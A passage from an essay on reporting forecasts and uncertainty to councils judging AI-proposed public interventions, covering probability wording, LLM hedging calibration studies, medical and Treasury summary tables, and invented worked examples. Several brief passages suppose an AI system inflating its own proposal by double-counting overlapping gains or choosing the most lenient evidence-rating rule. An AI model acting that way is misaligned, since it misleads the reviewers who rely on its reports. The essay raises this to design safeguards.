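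Advice about graphics is much more common than controlled tests of how they affect decisions. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) is a good example of such a test. People decided when to leave for a bus and earned money based on how well they chose. Some saw only a predicted arrival time, some also saw the uncertainty in words and numbers, and some saw a plot with 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. People shown the dots earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker would have expected to earn, 5 percentage points more than those shown only the predicted time. They also did better than those shown the text.

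A dot plot of the befriending forecast would put each dot at one equally likely gain in life satisfaction:

| Outcome | Dots out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Residents become less satisfied | 5 |
| Residents gain, but too little to justify the cost | 6 |
| The service is worth its cost | 39 |

A councillor can count these without knowing what a distribution is. But people in the bus experiment made the same kind of choice many times and could get used to the display, while a council may see one such plot a month.

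A bar chart would probably be a worse choice. Newman and Scholl (2012) found that people judge values inside a bar to be more likely than values just as far above its top. With a bar rising from zero to 0.30, a gain of 0.20 would seem more likely than a gain of 0.40, although both are equally likely under the forecast. Juanchich and colleagues' results suggest that a good graphic can't cancel the effect of the wording next to it, since the people who understood their graph best were the most affected by "unlikely".

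### Stating how good the evidence is

Readers also respond to statements about the quality of the evidence. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested one-line statements of this kind in three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK. Everyone read an estimate of how many people die out of every 100 who test positive for COVID-19. In the first experiment, some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. Either explanation lowered trust in the estimate by about a quarter of a standard deviation and willingness to base decisions on it by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

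Telling readers that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low" had much the same effect as telling them it was low, while telling them it was high had little effect. In the second experiment, trust rose slightly when the statement about quality mentioned agreement among experts, but not when it mentioned plenty of data. Overall, readers responded no differently to evidence described as high quality than to evidence with no statement about its quality.

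People seem to assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise. If the line rating the evidence is optional, vendors with weak evidence gain by leaving it out and vendors with strong evidence gain almost nothing by including it, so a city should require it. Adding a reason for the rating did not change how people responded, but a reason such as "three small trials, none in the UK" gives the reviewer something to check.

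### An AI system's own hedging words

When an official writes "probably", a councillor can ask what that means and may know from experience how often that official is right. An AI system's use of such words may match neither how people use them nor how often the system is right. Two studies from 2026 each examined one of these problems.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions of probability, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models included five full-size versions of GPT-5, up to GPT-5.5, and three Claude 4.5 models. Others were much older or smaller, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers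 for the other expressions tended to be higher than people's, with the widest gap for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

Suppose that the AI system writes that it is "possible" that the befriending contractor will fail halfway through the year, and means 51%. Failure would cost residents half of the 0.30 points. A councillor who takes "possible" to mean 37% will overestimate the expected gain by

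(0.51 − 0.37) × 0.15 ≈ 0.02 points,

which is worth about £0.5 million at £13,000 per WELLBY. The real confusion could be greater, because 37 is an average of people who take "possible" to mean almost no chance and people who take it to mean about even odds.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the same model what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, by 15. Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.4 nano, did worse than if they had answered "50" every time. If a vendor saves money by using a small model to put a forecast into words, the wording may therefore fail to convey the forecast accurately, even if a better model produced the number.

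Those tests concern what a word means to a model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at how often models are right when they use such words. They had models answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge using expressions of uncertainty, then found the number for each expression that best explained whether the answers were correct. All seven models are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3.1, two versions of Qwen2.5 and two small Llama 3 models.

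On science questions, the probability that best fit GPT-4o's "very likely" was 36%, compared with 85% for people, and for "almost certain" it was 68%, compared with 92%. GPT-4o's figure for "I think", which sounds weaker than either, was 71%. These figures are fragile. The figure for plain "likely" was zero, which is hard to believe as a general fact about GPT-4o and may reflect how seldom it used the word. But the overall result doesn't depend on any single word. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's expressions, read as a person would read them, were a worse guide to which answers were right than a coin toss. With numbers fitted to the model, they were only slightly better than a coin toss.

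A reader of "likely" would slightly underestimate the probability the model attaches to the word in the first study, and greatly overestimate how often GPT-4o is right when it uses the word in the second. These findings are compatible, because a model can use "likely" for a probability of 70% and be right 40% of the time. Neither study included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or covered forecasts about policy.

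Vivalt found that recent models' numerical intervals were about the right width, so the easiest remedy is to ask the AI system for numbers and delete the words it uses to describe uncertainty. If the city also wants words, a fixed rule can convert the numbers into them, so that "likely" means the same thing whichever model wrote the draft.

### Reliance on AI advice that admits doubt

Some experiments have tested whether people follow an AI system less when it expresses doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that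 could have been due to chance.

Numerical labels have had more mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of a model. When people could see the model's confidence in each prediction, they followed it more where it was confident and less where it wasn't, but their final predictions were no more accurate, apparently because they knew little that the model didn't. A councillor with experience of similar services might make better use of a warning of low confidence.

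Longer explanations can also make readers overconfident. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Mark Steyvers and others in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and became more confident in them when the explanations were longer, whether or not the answers were more accurate. An AI system that adds three pages of reasoning to a forecast could therefore make a reviewer more confident in it without giving any new reason to believe it.

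None of these experiments compared doubt about the size of an effect with doubt about the evidence, or with doubt about whether a result from one city applies in another. A reviewer might well respond differently to each. Doubt about the size of an effect could be a reason to run a pilot, while doubt about whether a result applies elsewhere could be a reason to contact the city where it was found.

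### Whether a better report leads to better decisions

Most of the experiments above measured trust or understanding, but the Impact Assessment Card experiment came closer to what a reviewer does. Bogucka and colleagues had earlier designed a full report template. They used three focus groups to help condense such a report into a one-page card that describes an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and data, largely in grids that show whom each benefit or risk affects.

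They then recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person read about two invented systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. One came with the card and the other with a longer report on the same topics. After reading about each system, the person wrote an email for or against it. Two members of the research team scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

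| | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The differences are large and in the same direction for all three groups. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than the experts who had the report. 70% of the public preferred the card, compared with 58% of the developers and 58% of the compliance experts.

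However, a high-scoring email did not necessarily reflect a good decision. The scorers gave high marks for a clear recommendation with varied arguments about risks, benefits, data and mitigations. The card lists those topics in a grid, so some people may have scored well by working through them. More importantly, an email could get full marks whether it supported or opposed the system, so a well-argued email in favour of the face-recognising checkout counted as a success even if the checkout was a bad idea.

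It would be useful to test whether better reports lead reviewers to approve more of the proposals they should approve. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) sets out what such a test requires. Participants need to know the options, the possible outcomes, how good each option would be in each outcome, and enough about the probabilities to work out the best choice. The researchers should then judge each choice by its expected result, given what the participant knew. For example, taking an umbrella because rain is forecast is not a mistake, even if the day turns out dry.

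Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of people making decisions with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, for a perfectly rational person to find the best answer. In the other 29, participants may have seemed biased because they had to guess what the researchers wanted.

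A city could run a proper test with invented proposals. Suppose that each one gains £6 million if it works and loses £3 million if it doesn't. Half of the proposals have a 40% chance of working and half have a 20% chance. The expected values are

40% chance: 0.4 × £6m − 0.6 × £3m = £0.6 million

20% chance: 0.2 × £6m − 0.8 × £3m = −£1.2 million.

The best possible reviewer approves every proposal of the first kind and none of the second, gaining an average of £0.3 million per proposal. Approving everything loses £0.3 million per proposal, and rejecting everything gains nothing. If reviewers using a dot plot gained an average of £0.2 million per proposal, they would have achieved two-thirds of the maximum gain.

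If the report gives only the word "unlikely", which covers both probabilities on NATO's scale, reviewers can do no better than reject every proposal. It would be wrong to call them too cautious, because the fault is in the document.

Hullman and colleagues also distinguish the ways a decision can go wrong. A reviewer may start with mistaken beliefs, misread the report, give the new information too much or too little weight, or understand it all and still choose badly. If the city asks reviewers for the probability of success as well as their vote, it can tell a misreading from a poor choice. Rewording the report would help with misreadings but probably not with poor choices.

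Councillors with different values will not all accept the same scoring rule, but the test can still show whether they understood a forecast well enough to act on their own values.

### Short reports and false reassurance

The card experiment favours short documents, and an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues (2023), which Bogucka and colleagues cite, partly supports this conclusion. People without expertise found a short model card easier to understand than a longer one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Some people who used the Impact Assessment Card reacted similarly, including one developer who suspected that something was missing from the big picture.

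That suspicion is healthy, and readers who lack it are a greater worry. A one-page report on the befriending service could give the gain of 0.30 points and the 78% chance of success but leave out the 2% chance that criminals exploit a leak of residents' details. The omission would make the report easier to read, but it would remove the item most likely to change a reader's mind.

The usual answer is a layered report, with a one-page summary and the details behind it. Bogucka and colleagues' card has a code that links to the full report, and they don't think the card should replace the report where someone needs comprehensive evidence. They suggest combining the two but did not test a combination. Busy people stop at the first layer, so the summary should include anything that could change a reviewer's vote. That usually means the rare disaster, the break-even value and the quality of the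 evidence. The discount rate for a one-year service can go at the back because it wouldn't affect the decision.

### Presentation rules and the evidence for them

"Strong" in the table means that several experiments agree on the effect. Most participants were members of the public answering online surveys, so even the rules rated strong involve some guesswork about how a council would respond.

| Rule | Evidence | Strength |
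|---|---|---|
| Give a central estimate with a range, never just a vague caveat | Van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues | Strong on trust; weak on understanding |
| Put the break-even value next to the range | Readers hardly reacted to the width of a range on its own | Weak; nobody seems to have tested the remedy |
| Put the number in the same sentence as any probability word | Budescu and colleagues; Wintle and colleagues; the NATO experiment | Strong |
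| Write "a 10% chance that", not "unlikely", for a risk that matters | Juanchich and colleagues | Strong on what readers attend to; weak on decisions |
| Rate the quality of the evidence every time, including when it is good | Schneider and colleagues | Strong, but on one topic |
| Take numbers from the AI system and delete its hedging words | Petridis and colleagues; Duan and colleagues | Weak for current models and for policy |
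| Use counts for people affected, such as "20 out of 2,000 residents" | Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, on medical tests | Strong for medical tests; weak for policy |
| If there is room for a graphic, use dots in place of a bar | Fernandes and colleagues, on bus times | Weak |
| Fit the main points on one page | Bogucka and colleagues | Weak; one experiment on speed and emails, none on decisions |
| Keep anything that could change the vote on that page | The risk of false reassurance | Weak; an argument, with no experiment behind it |

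## Tables that show effects and uncertainty together

Drug regulators, medical researchers and the UK Treasury already use short tables that list each effect beside its uncertainty. They designed these tables for human authors, but most of the columns would also suit reports on interventions proposed by AI systems.

### The European effects table

In its 1995 approval of the cancer drug docetaxel, the European Medicines Agency wrote that committee members agreed there were enough clinical data to support the drug's safety and efficacy (quoted in Kouroumalis, 2017, *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*). Readers could not tell from that sentence how large the benefits were or which harms had worried the committee.

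Since 2015 the agency's reports on new medicines have included an effects table, with one row for each main benefit or harm. The columns give the effect, a short definition, the unit, the result in the comparison group, the result with the drug, the uncertainties and strength of the evidence, and references to the full report. The first published table covered lenvatinib, a drug for thyroid cancer, in a trial where 261 patients took the drug and 131 took a placebo. Four of its rows, in simpler wording, are:

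| Effect | Unit | Placebo | Lenvatinib | Uncertainties and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | Months | 3.6 | 18.3 | Consistent and significant effect |
| Median survival | Months | Not estimable | Not estimable | Patients switching treatment distorted the comparison |
| Severe high blood pressure | % of patients | 3.8 | 42.9 | A larger group of patients showed the same risk |
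| Deaths related to treatment | % of patients | 0 | 2.3 | Low numbers |

The drug looks like a clear success in the first row, since it held back the cancer for more than a year longer than the placebo. The second row shows that it was not yet clear whether patients lived longer, because the estimates ranged from a 43% lower rate of death to a 12% higher one. The 2.3% in the last row represents only six patients.

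The references column can also record what regulators will do about a doubt. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) gives the example of vandetanib, another thyroid cancer drug. The drug might work less well for people without a certain mutation, but few patients in the trial definitely lacked it, so the table lists a further study of such patients after approval. For the risk of dangerous heart rhythms, the table lists restricting the drug to patients with symptoms and aggressive disease. The table for the invented befriending service could list a plan to survey residents with poor hearing separately, beside the doubt about them.

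When the agency tried out the table, it asked respondents to rate statements about it from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). Kouroumalis reports an average of 1.1 for the statement that the table improved clarity, but only 0.4 for the statement that it did not oversimplify. Some respondents feared that readers would look at the table and miss the rest of the evidence. Others complained of extra work, or pointed out that each assessor decided which outcomes to include.

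The freedom to choose the table's rows would matter more if an AI system filled in the table for its own proposal. Even honest assessors have made mistakes in choosing rows. One table for an arthritis drug listed remission and low disease activity as two benefits, although every patient in remission also has low disease activity. An AI system could similarly list less loneliness, more friendship and higher life satisfaction as three separate gains, even though they overlap.

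Assessors have had little guidance on how to fill in the uncertainties column. Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025), in *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, found that assessors using the agency's templates were told to describe key uncertainties but not how. They collected 263 uncertainties from the reports on 64 cancer drugs. In some entries assessors named a missing trial, in others they wrote only that efficacy was unknown, and in others they asked for more data without explaining why. A reader who sees only that "overall survival is uncertain" can't tell why it is uncertain or whether anyone plans to find out.

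Their remedy is to state four things: the cause of the doubt, its subject, its type, and the strategy for dealing with it. For the befriending service, an entry might be: "Because the trials lasted six months (cause), the effect later in the year (subject) is unknown for lack of data (type). The city will survey residents at nine months (strategy)."

Zafiropoulos and colleagues consulted only two experienced assessors about the structure and studied only approved cancer drugs. They also acknowledge that the structure doesn't include how much each doubt matters, which a council would probably want to know first. The entry above needs one more sentence: "If the effect vanished after six months, the average gain over the year would halve."

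### GRADE's ratings of certainty

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is a method of rating how far people can trust a body of evidence. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, uses it in "summary of findings" tables. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, limit these tables to seven outcomes, harms included. One of their examples is about wearing compression stockings on long flights:

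| Outcome | Without stockings | With stockings | Relative effect | People (studies) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot without symptoms, in low-risk travellers | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 (0 to 3) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | 2,637 (9) | High |
| Swelling, from 0 to 10 | 6 to 9 | 4.7 lower (4.5 to 4.9) | Not applicable | 1,246 (6) | Low |
| Death | No deaths | No deaths | Not estimable | 2,821 (9) | No rating |

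The swelling row shows why a table needs a certainty rating as well as a range. The interval is very narrow, but the certainty is low because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the people using it knew who had worn stockings. A larger trial with the same faults would narrow the interval further without changing the certainty rating.

If none of 2,821 people die, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 2,821, or 1 in 940, at 95% confidence, so the last row does not prove safety. The same calculation, called the "rule of three", works for any harm that has not been observed yet.

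There are four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias, when researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results;
- inconsistency, when the studies disagree and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, when the people, treatment or outcomes differ from the ones in question;
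- imprecision, when the range is too wide;
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results are probably missing.

*Core GRADE 2* (2025) sets out a rule for imprecision in a simplified version of the method. Reviewers who want to know whether an effect is important lower the rating if the 95% interval crosses the smallest difference that matters to patients. A city could use the break-even effect of 0.115 points as its threshold.

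Ratings can also rise, mainly for non-randomised studies. The usual reasons are a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or remaining differences between the groups that would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Some harms don't need a comparison group at all. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, a bowel examination. About 1.64 per 1,000 had bleeding serious enough for a hospital stay within 30 days. Such bleeding is very rare among other people in a given month, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of the harm. Leaks from a befriending service are similar, because without the service there would be no contractor to leak anything. The city could estimate that risk by counting leaks at comparable contractors.

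The ratings are less objective than they look. Reviewers decide how many faults make a study "high risk", and Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews with different rules: one required a single fault, another two out of seven, and the third three out of eight. They say nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. An AI system that rates the evidence for its own proposal could pick the most lenient rule, so the city should set the rule beforehand.

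Another weakness is that the range in the "with stockings" column reflects uncertainty about the relative effect but treats the risk without stockings as known. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a treatment that always cuts a risk by a quarter, which lowers a risk of 80% to 60% but a risk of 20% only to 15%. For this reason, Guyatt, Yao and colleagues (2025) use separate rows for groups with very different starting risks. The weakness matters more for AI proposals than for medicines because an AI system also has to forecast how residents would fare without its proposal, and a table in this format would leave out the uncertainty in that forecast.

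### Whether readers understand such tables

There is good evidence that tables help people find facts. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 people in the UK the benefits and harms of a treatment, either in a simple table or in prose with the same content. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, and people who were bad with numbers also benefited. It did not change how much people trusted the information or which treatment they would recommend.

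*The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* describes a small trial in which some readers of a medical review also got a summary of findings table. Of the readers with the table, 93% correctly answered a question about the risk without treatment, compared with 44% of those who had only the review. For a question about the risk with treatment, the figures were 87% and 11%.

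Details of the format can matter just as much. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* reports a trial of a newer version of the table, which gives the difference in risk in its own column so that readers don't have to subtract. The share of readers who could work out the difference was 63 percentage points higher than with the standard version. In another study it covers, a policy brief led people without an opinion on the evidence to form one, but people who already had an opinion kept it. Councillors who have made up their minds about befriending may be just as hard to persuade.

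Tables work less well when readers have to combine entries. Vitlov, Bralić and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Expert, Clinician, and Health Care User Interactions*, tested 40 experts in evidence reviews, 40 clinicians and 40 members of the public on four tables. Nearly everyone could find a single figure in the simplest tables. In the hardest table, many questions depended on two cells, and 34% of people got one of these questions wrong. The typical expert answered five of the six factual questions about that table correctly, no better than the typical member of the public.

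The test was harder than ordinary reading because people could uncover only one cell at a time. Even so, if a council's decision depends on combining two entries, the author should do the calculation and print the result.

### The Treasury's appraisal summary table

The effects table and GRADE usually compare one treatment with one alternative. HM Treasury recommends a table with a row for each shortlisted option, always including business as usual. The first column describes the option and explains why it is preferred or inferior. In the other columns, officials have to give "expected values and key uncertainties" for net value and related measures, effects that have no price, and the cost to public finances. They also have to show who gains or loses, with expected effects and key uncertainties.

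In HM Treasury's worked example, the objective is to cut coastal pollution by 95%. Four of the five options are:

| Option | Net value | Benefit-cost ratio | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | £25m (± £5m) | 3.0 | Inferior: cuts pollution by only 60% |
| Alder: regulate businesses | £55m (± £5m) | 2.9 | Inferior: higher unpriced costs and a worse distribution |
| Beech: expand the clean-up team | £55m (± £5m) | 2.3 | Preferred: compelling unpriced benefits and a reasonable ratio |
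| Cherry: invest in new technology | £60m (± £20m) | 3.0 | Inferior: riskier |

The preferred option has the lowest ratio of the four and a lower central value than Cherry. An AI system that ranked options by either number would have chosen a different one. If the ranges are 80% intervals and the errors are independent, Cherry would be worth more than Beech about 62% of the time. A reviewer who cared only about average net value should therefore prefer Cherry.

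The table contains decent reasons for choosing Beech, but they are scattered. Cherry would cut pollution by between 90% and 100%, so it might miss the 95% objective. It could cost the public sector as much as £70 million, compared with £60 million for Beech. Beech would also hire people who had been unemployed, a benefit that has not been given a monetary value. "£5 million more on average, but may miss the objective" would be a better summary of Cherry than "Riskier", because a councillor could then disagree with the choice without first having to work out the reasons for it.

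### What is missing for AI proposals

An intervention report can combine features that are unique to each of the three formats. The effects table has space to describe the uncertainty about each benefit and harm beside it. GRADE has explicit rules for judging the evidence, and the Treasury's table shows the rejected options and the people who lose out.

None of these tables has a field for who or what produced an estimate, how accurate that source's earlier forecasts were, how many options it searched, or when someone will check the result. That is reasonable for documents by named officials or scientists who follow a known procedure, and some of the information exists elsewhere. For example, HM Treasury tells officials to measure past forecast errors and to have an evaluation plan before a proposal goes for final approval, but neither appears in its summary table. The table also shows the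 shortlisted options without the number considered before them. When an AI system produces the estimates, a reviewer needs these details to decide how far to believe the other figures.

### A completed report for the befriending service

The following report is for the invented befriending service. Every entry is invented except the Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY. "Unadjusted" figures are the AI system's own, and "adjusted" figures take into account what comparable programmes achieved.

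| Item | Invented entry | How sure, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to fund a year of telephone befriending for 2,000 isolated older residents, for £3 million | The contract fixes the price |
| Comparison | The same residents with the city's existing services | Cuts to those services would change the effect |
| Gain in life satisfaction (0 to 10), adjusted | 0.16 points on average over the year | 80% chance of 0.00 to 0.32; worth its cost at 0.115 or more |
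| The same gain, unadjusted | 0.30 points | 80% chance of 0.00 to 0.60; a raw estimate from evidence on befriending alone |
| Comparable programmes | All services for lonely people, which gain 0.10 points on average | Using only telephone services gives 0.09 points and a net loss of £0.7 million |
| Net value | £1.1 million adjusted; £4.8 million unadjusted | Chance of being worth its cost: 63% adjusted, 78% unadjusted |
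| Rare disaster, not in the figures above | A 2% chance that criminals exploit a leak of residents' details and average life satisfaction falls by 3 points | With this risk, net value is −£0.5 million adjusted and £3.1 million unadjusted; the 2% is a guess |
| Other harms, already in the figures | A 10% chance that the calls leave residents less satisfied on average; a 25% chance that the contractor fails halfway | The second figure comes from the city's past contracts |
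| Who gains or loses | Residents who now rate their lives at 5.9 on average; those living alone probably gain most, and no group loses a service | The trials left out people with dementia or severe hearing loss |
| Quality of evidence | Very low: three small trials, none in the UK | Residents knew they were getting calls and rated their own lives |
| Other options | Ten compared, from 140 drafted; an exercise class to prevent falls is worth £2.2 million adjusted, £3.3 million unadjusted | The class ranks first after adjustment because its trials are better |
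| Source of the forecast | AI system, version 3.2; its vendor earns a fee if the city approves | Model card (linked): no published test on social programmes |
| Track record | 14 of 20 earlier results fell inside its 80% intervals | The city's analysts ran the test; only 3 of the trials were about loneliness |
| Condition for starting | The contractor stores only first names and telephone numbers | Cuts the chance of the disaster to about 0.2%; adjusted net value becomes £0.95 million |
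| Conditions for stopping | Any serious leak; or, at three months, fewer than half of residents taking calls or a measured gain below zero | The city can leave at three months after paying a quarter of the price |
| Check | June 2028, by the city's analysts, against 400 applicants who lost a lottery for places | The measured gain will be uncertain by about 0.14 points either way |
| Risk register (linked) | Line 4, contractor failure; line 7, data leak | The city's project manager owns both |

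The AI system recommended befriending, but the exercise class ranks first after adjustment. The class's forecast has a weight of 0.7 in the example, compared with 0.29 for befriending's, so the adjustment lowers it less. A council might still choose befriending because isolated residents have worse lives to begin with, but it would know that the choice depends on that judgement.

The possible leak matters even more. A 2% chance of a leak makes the adjusted net value negative, and the service breaks even at about 1.4%. Nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk by judgement alone. By the rule of three, the city would need about 220 comparable contracts without such a leak to be fairly confident that the chance was below 1.4%. Stopping the contractor from holding the details is much easier, and this condition is worth about £1.5 million on average, far more than better research on the 2% could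 be.

The certainty rating is "very low" because the trials start at high and lose one level each for bias, indirectness and imprecision. The adjusted forecast already allows for the trials' small size, so imprecision is no reason to lower the forecast further. Residents will always know whether someone is telephoning them, so no trial of befriending could hide who was in which group. A council that funded only services with high-certainty evidence would fund hardly any like this. *Core GRADE 7* generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and makes others conditional. A council could similarly approve the service with conditions, or start with fewer residents.

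The stopping rule balances the risk of cancelling a worthwhile service against the risk of continuing an ineffective one. If the true gain is 0.16 points, there is about a 7% chance that the measured gain would fall below zero and the city would cancel a worthwhile service. Moving the threshold up to the break-even value of 0.115 would raise that chance to about 35%. If the calls do nothing, the city would stop them about 86% of the time with the higher threshold but only half the time with the lower one. These figures assume that the three-month survey is as precise as the final one.

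The summary page for befriending should contain the adjusted gain with its break-even value, the rare disaster, the evidence rating, the exercise class and the conditions.

### A small chance of irreversible harm

Suppose that an AI system proposes storing treated waste water in the water-bearing rock beneath a city, for use in droughts. The storage would be worth £40 million. There is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that it permanently contaminates the city's drinking water, a loss of £10 billion. The expected net value is

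£40 million − 0.001 × £10,000 million = £30 million.

This invented proposal would look much better in the form than befriending does. The rare-disaster row would at least show the contamination, and it could also give the chance at which the storage stops being worthwhile, 1 in 250. But showing from experience alone that the true chance is lower than that would take about 750 similar schemes without contamination, and there may not be that many in the world.

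Several other rows would be almost useless. A record of 20 forecasts provides almost no evidence about events this rare. A condition for stopping doesn't help if the damage is permanent by the time a test well detects it. The later check would probably find clean water whether the proposal was wise or reckless. If a reviewer thought contamination risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 were equally likely, a clean result would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 50.2%. A fully completed form could give the false impression that the city had the risk under control.

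An extra entry on whether the harm can be undone would help a little, mainly because reviewers would know not to rely on the later check. Changing the proposal would be more useful. European regulators limited the possible harm from vandetanib by restricting who could take it, and the city could first try the storage in separate rock that doesn't supply drinking water. The trial would not measure a 1 in 1,000 risk, but it could reveal a serious flaw in the design.

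The rare-disaster row also needs to show the risk without the proposal, because doing nothing can cause permanent harm too. Without stored water, a severe drought might lead the city to pump so much groundwater that sea water permanently contaminates it. If the chance of that were 1 in 500 and the storage prevented it, the proposal would halve the risk of losing the water supply, despite carrying some risk of permanent harm itself. Both figures would be guesses, and the form can't make them more reliable.

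### A benefit without a welfare unit

Suppose an AI system proposes taking mobile polling stations to care homes, at a cost of £200,000 per election. It forecasts 1,500 extra voters, with an 80% interval of 600 to 2,400. Much of the form works as before, including the comparison, the range, the evidence rating and the date of the check. But no entry under net value would make sense, because the main reason for helping people to vote is that they have a right to, whether or not it makes them happier.

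The council can still work out a cost per person, as with the paths along the flood barrier: £133 per extra voter, or between £83 and £333 across the interval. It could compare this with the cost of other ways to raise turnout, such as posting reminders. It couldn't use the figure to choose between polling stations and befriending. HM Treasury warns against using its own summary measures to compare proposals with different objectives.

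An AI system that has to fill in every field would probably enter a number anyway. It might forecast that voting raises each new voter's life satisfaction by 0.02 points for a year. That would be worth £390,000, so the proposal would pass. At 0.01 points it would be worth £195,000, and the proposal would fail by £5,000. Neither result has much to do with whether people in care homes should be able to vote. The form should allow "no welfare estimate" as an answer and require a reason for it.

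The row on who gains or loses is normally one of the most useful, but for this proposal, councillors could use it to work out which party the extra voters would support. The row should therefore cover access, such as how many of the residents can't travel, and leave out anything that predicts their votes.

The form also can't help a proposal that is rejected before anyone writes a report. If an AI system ranks 140 drafts by net value and treats a missing value as zero, it will drop the polling station proposal at that stage. The city's log of rejected options should therefore mark those that had no price, so that a person can look at them separately.
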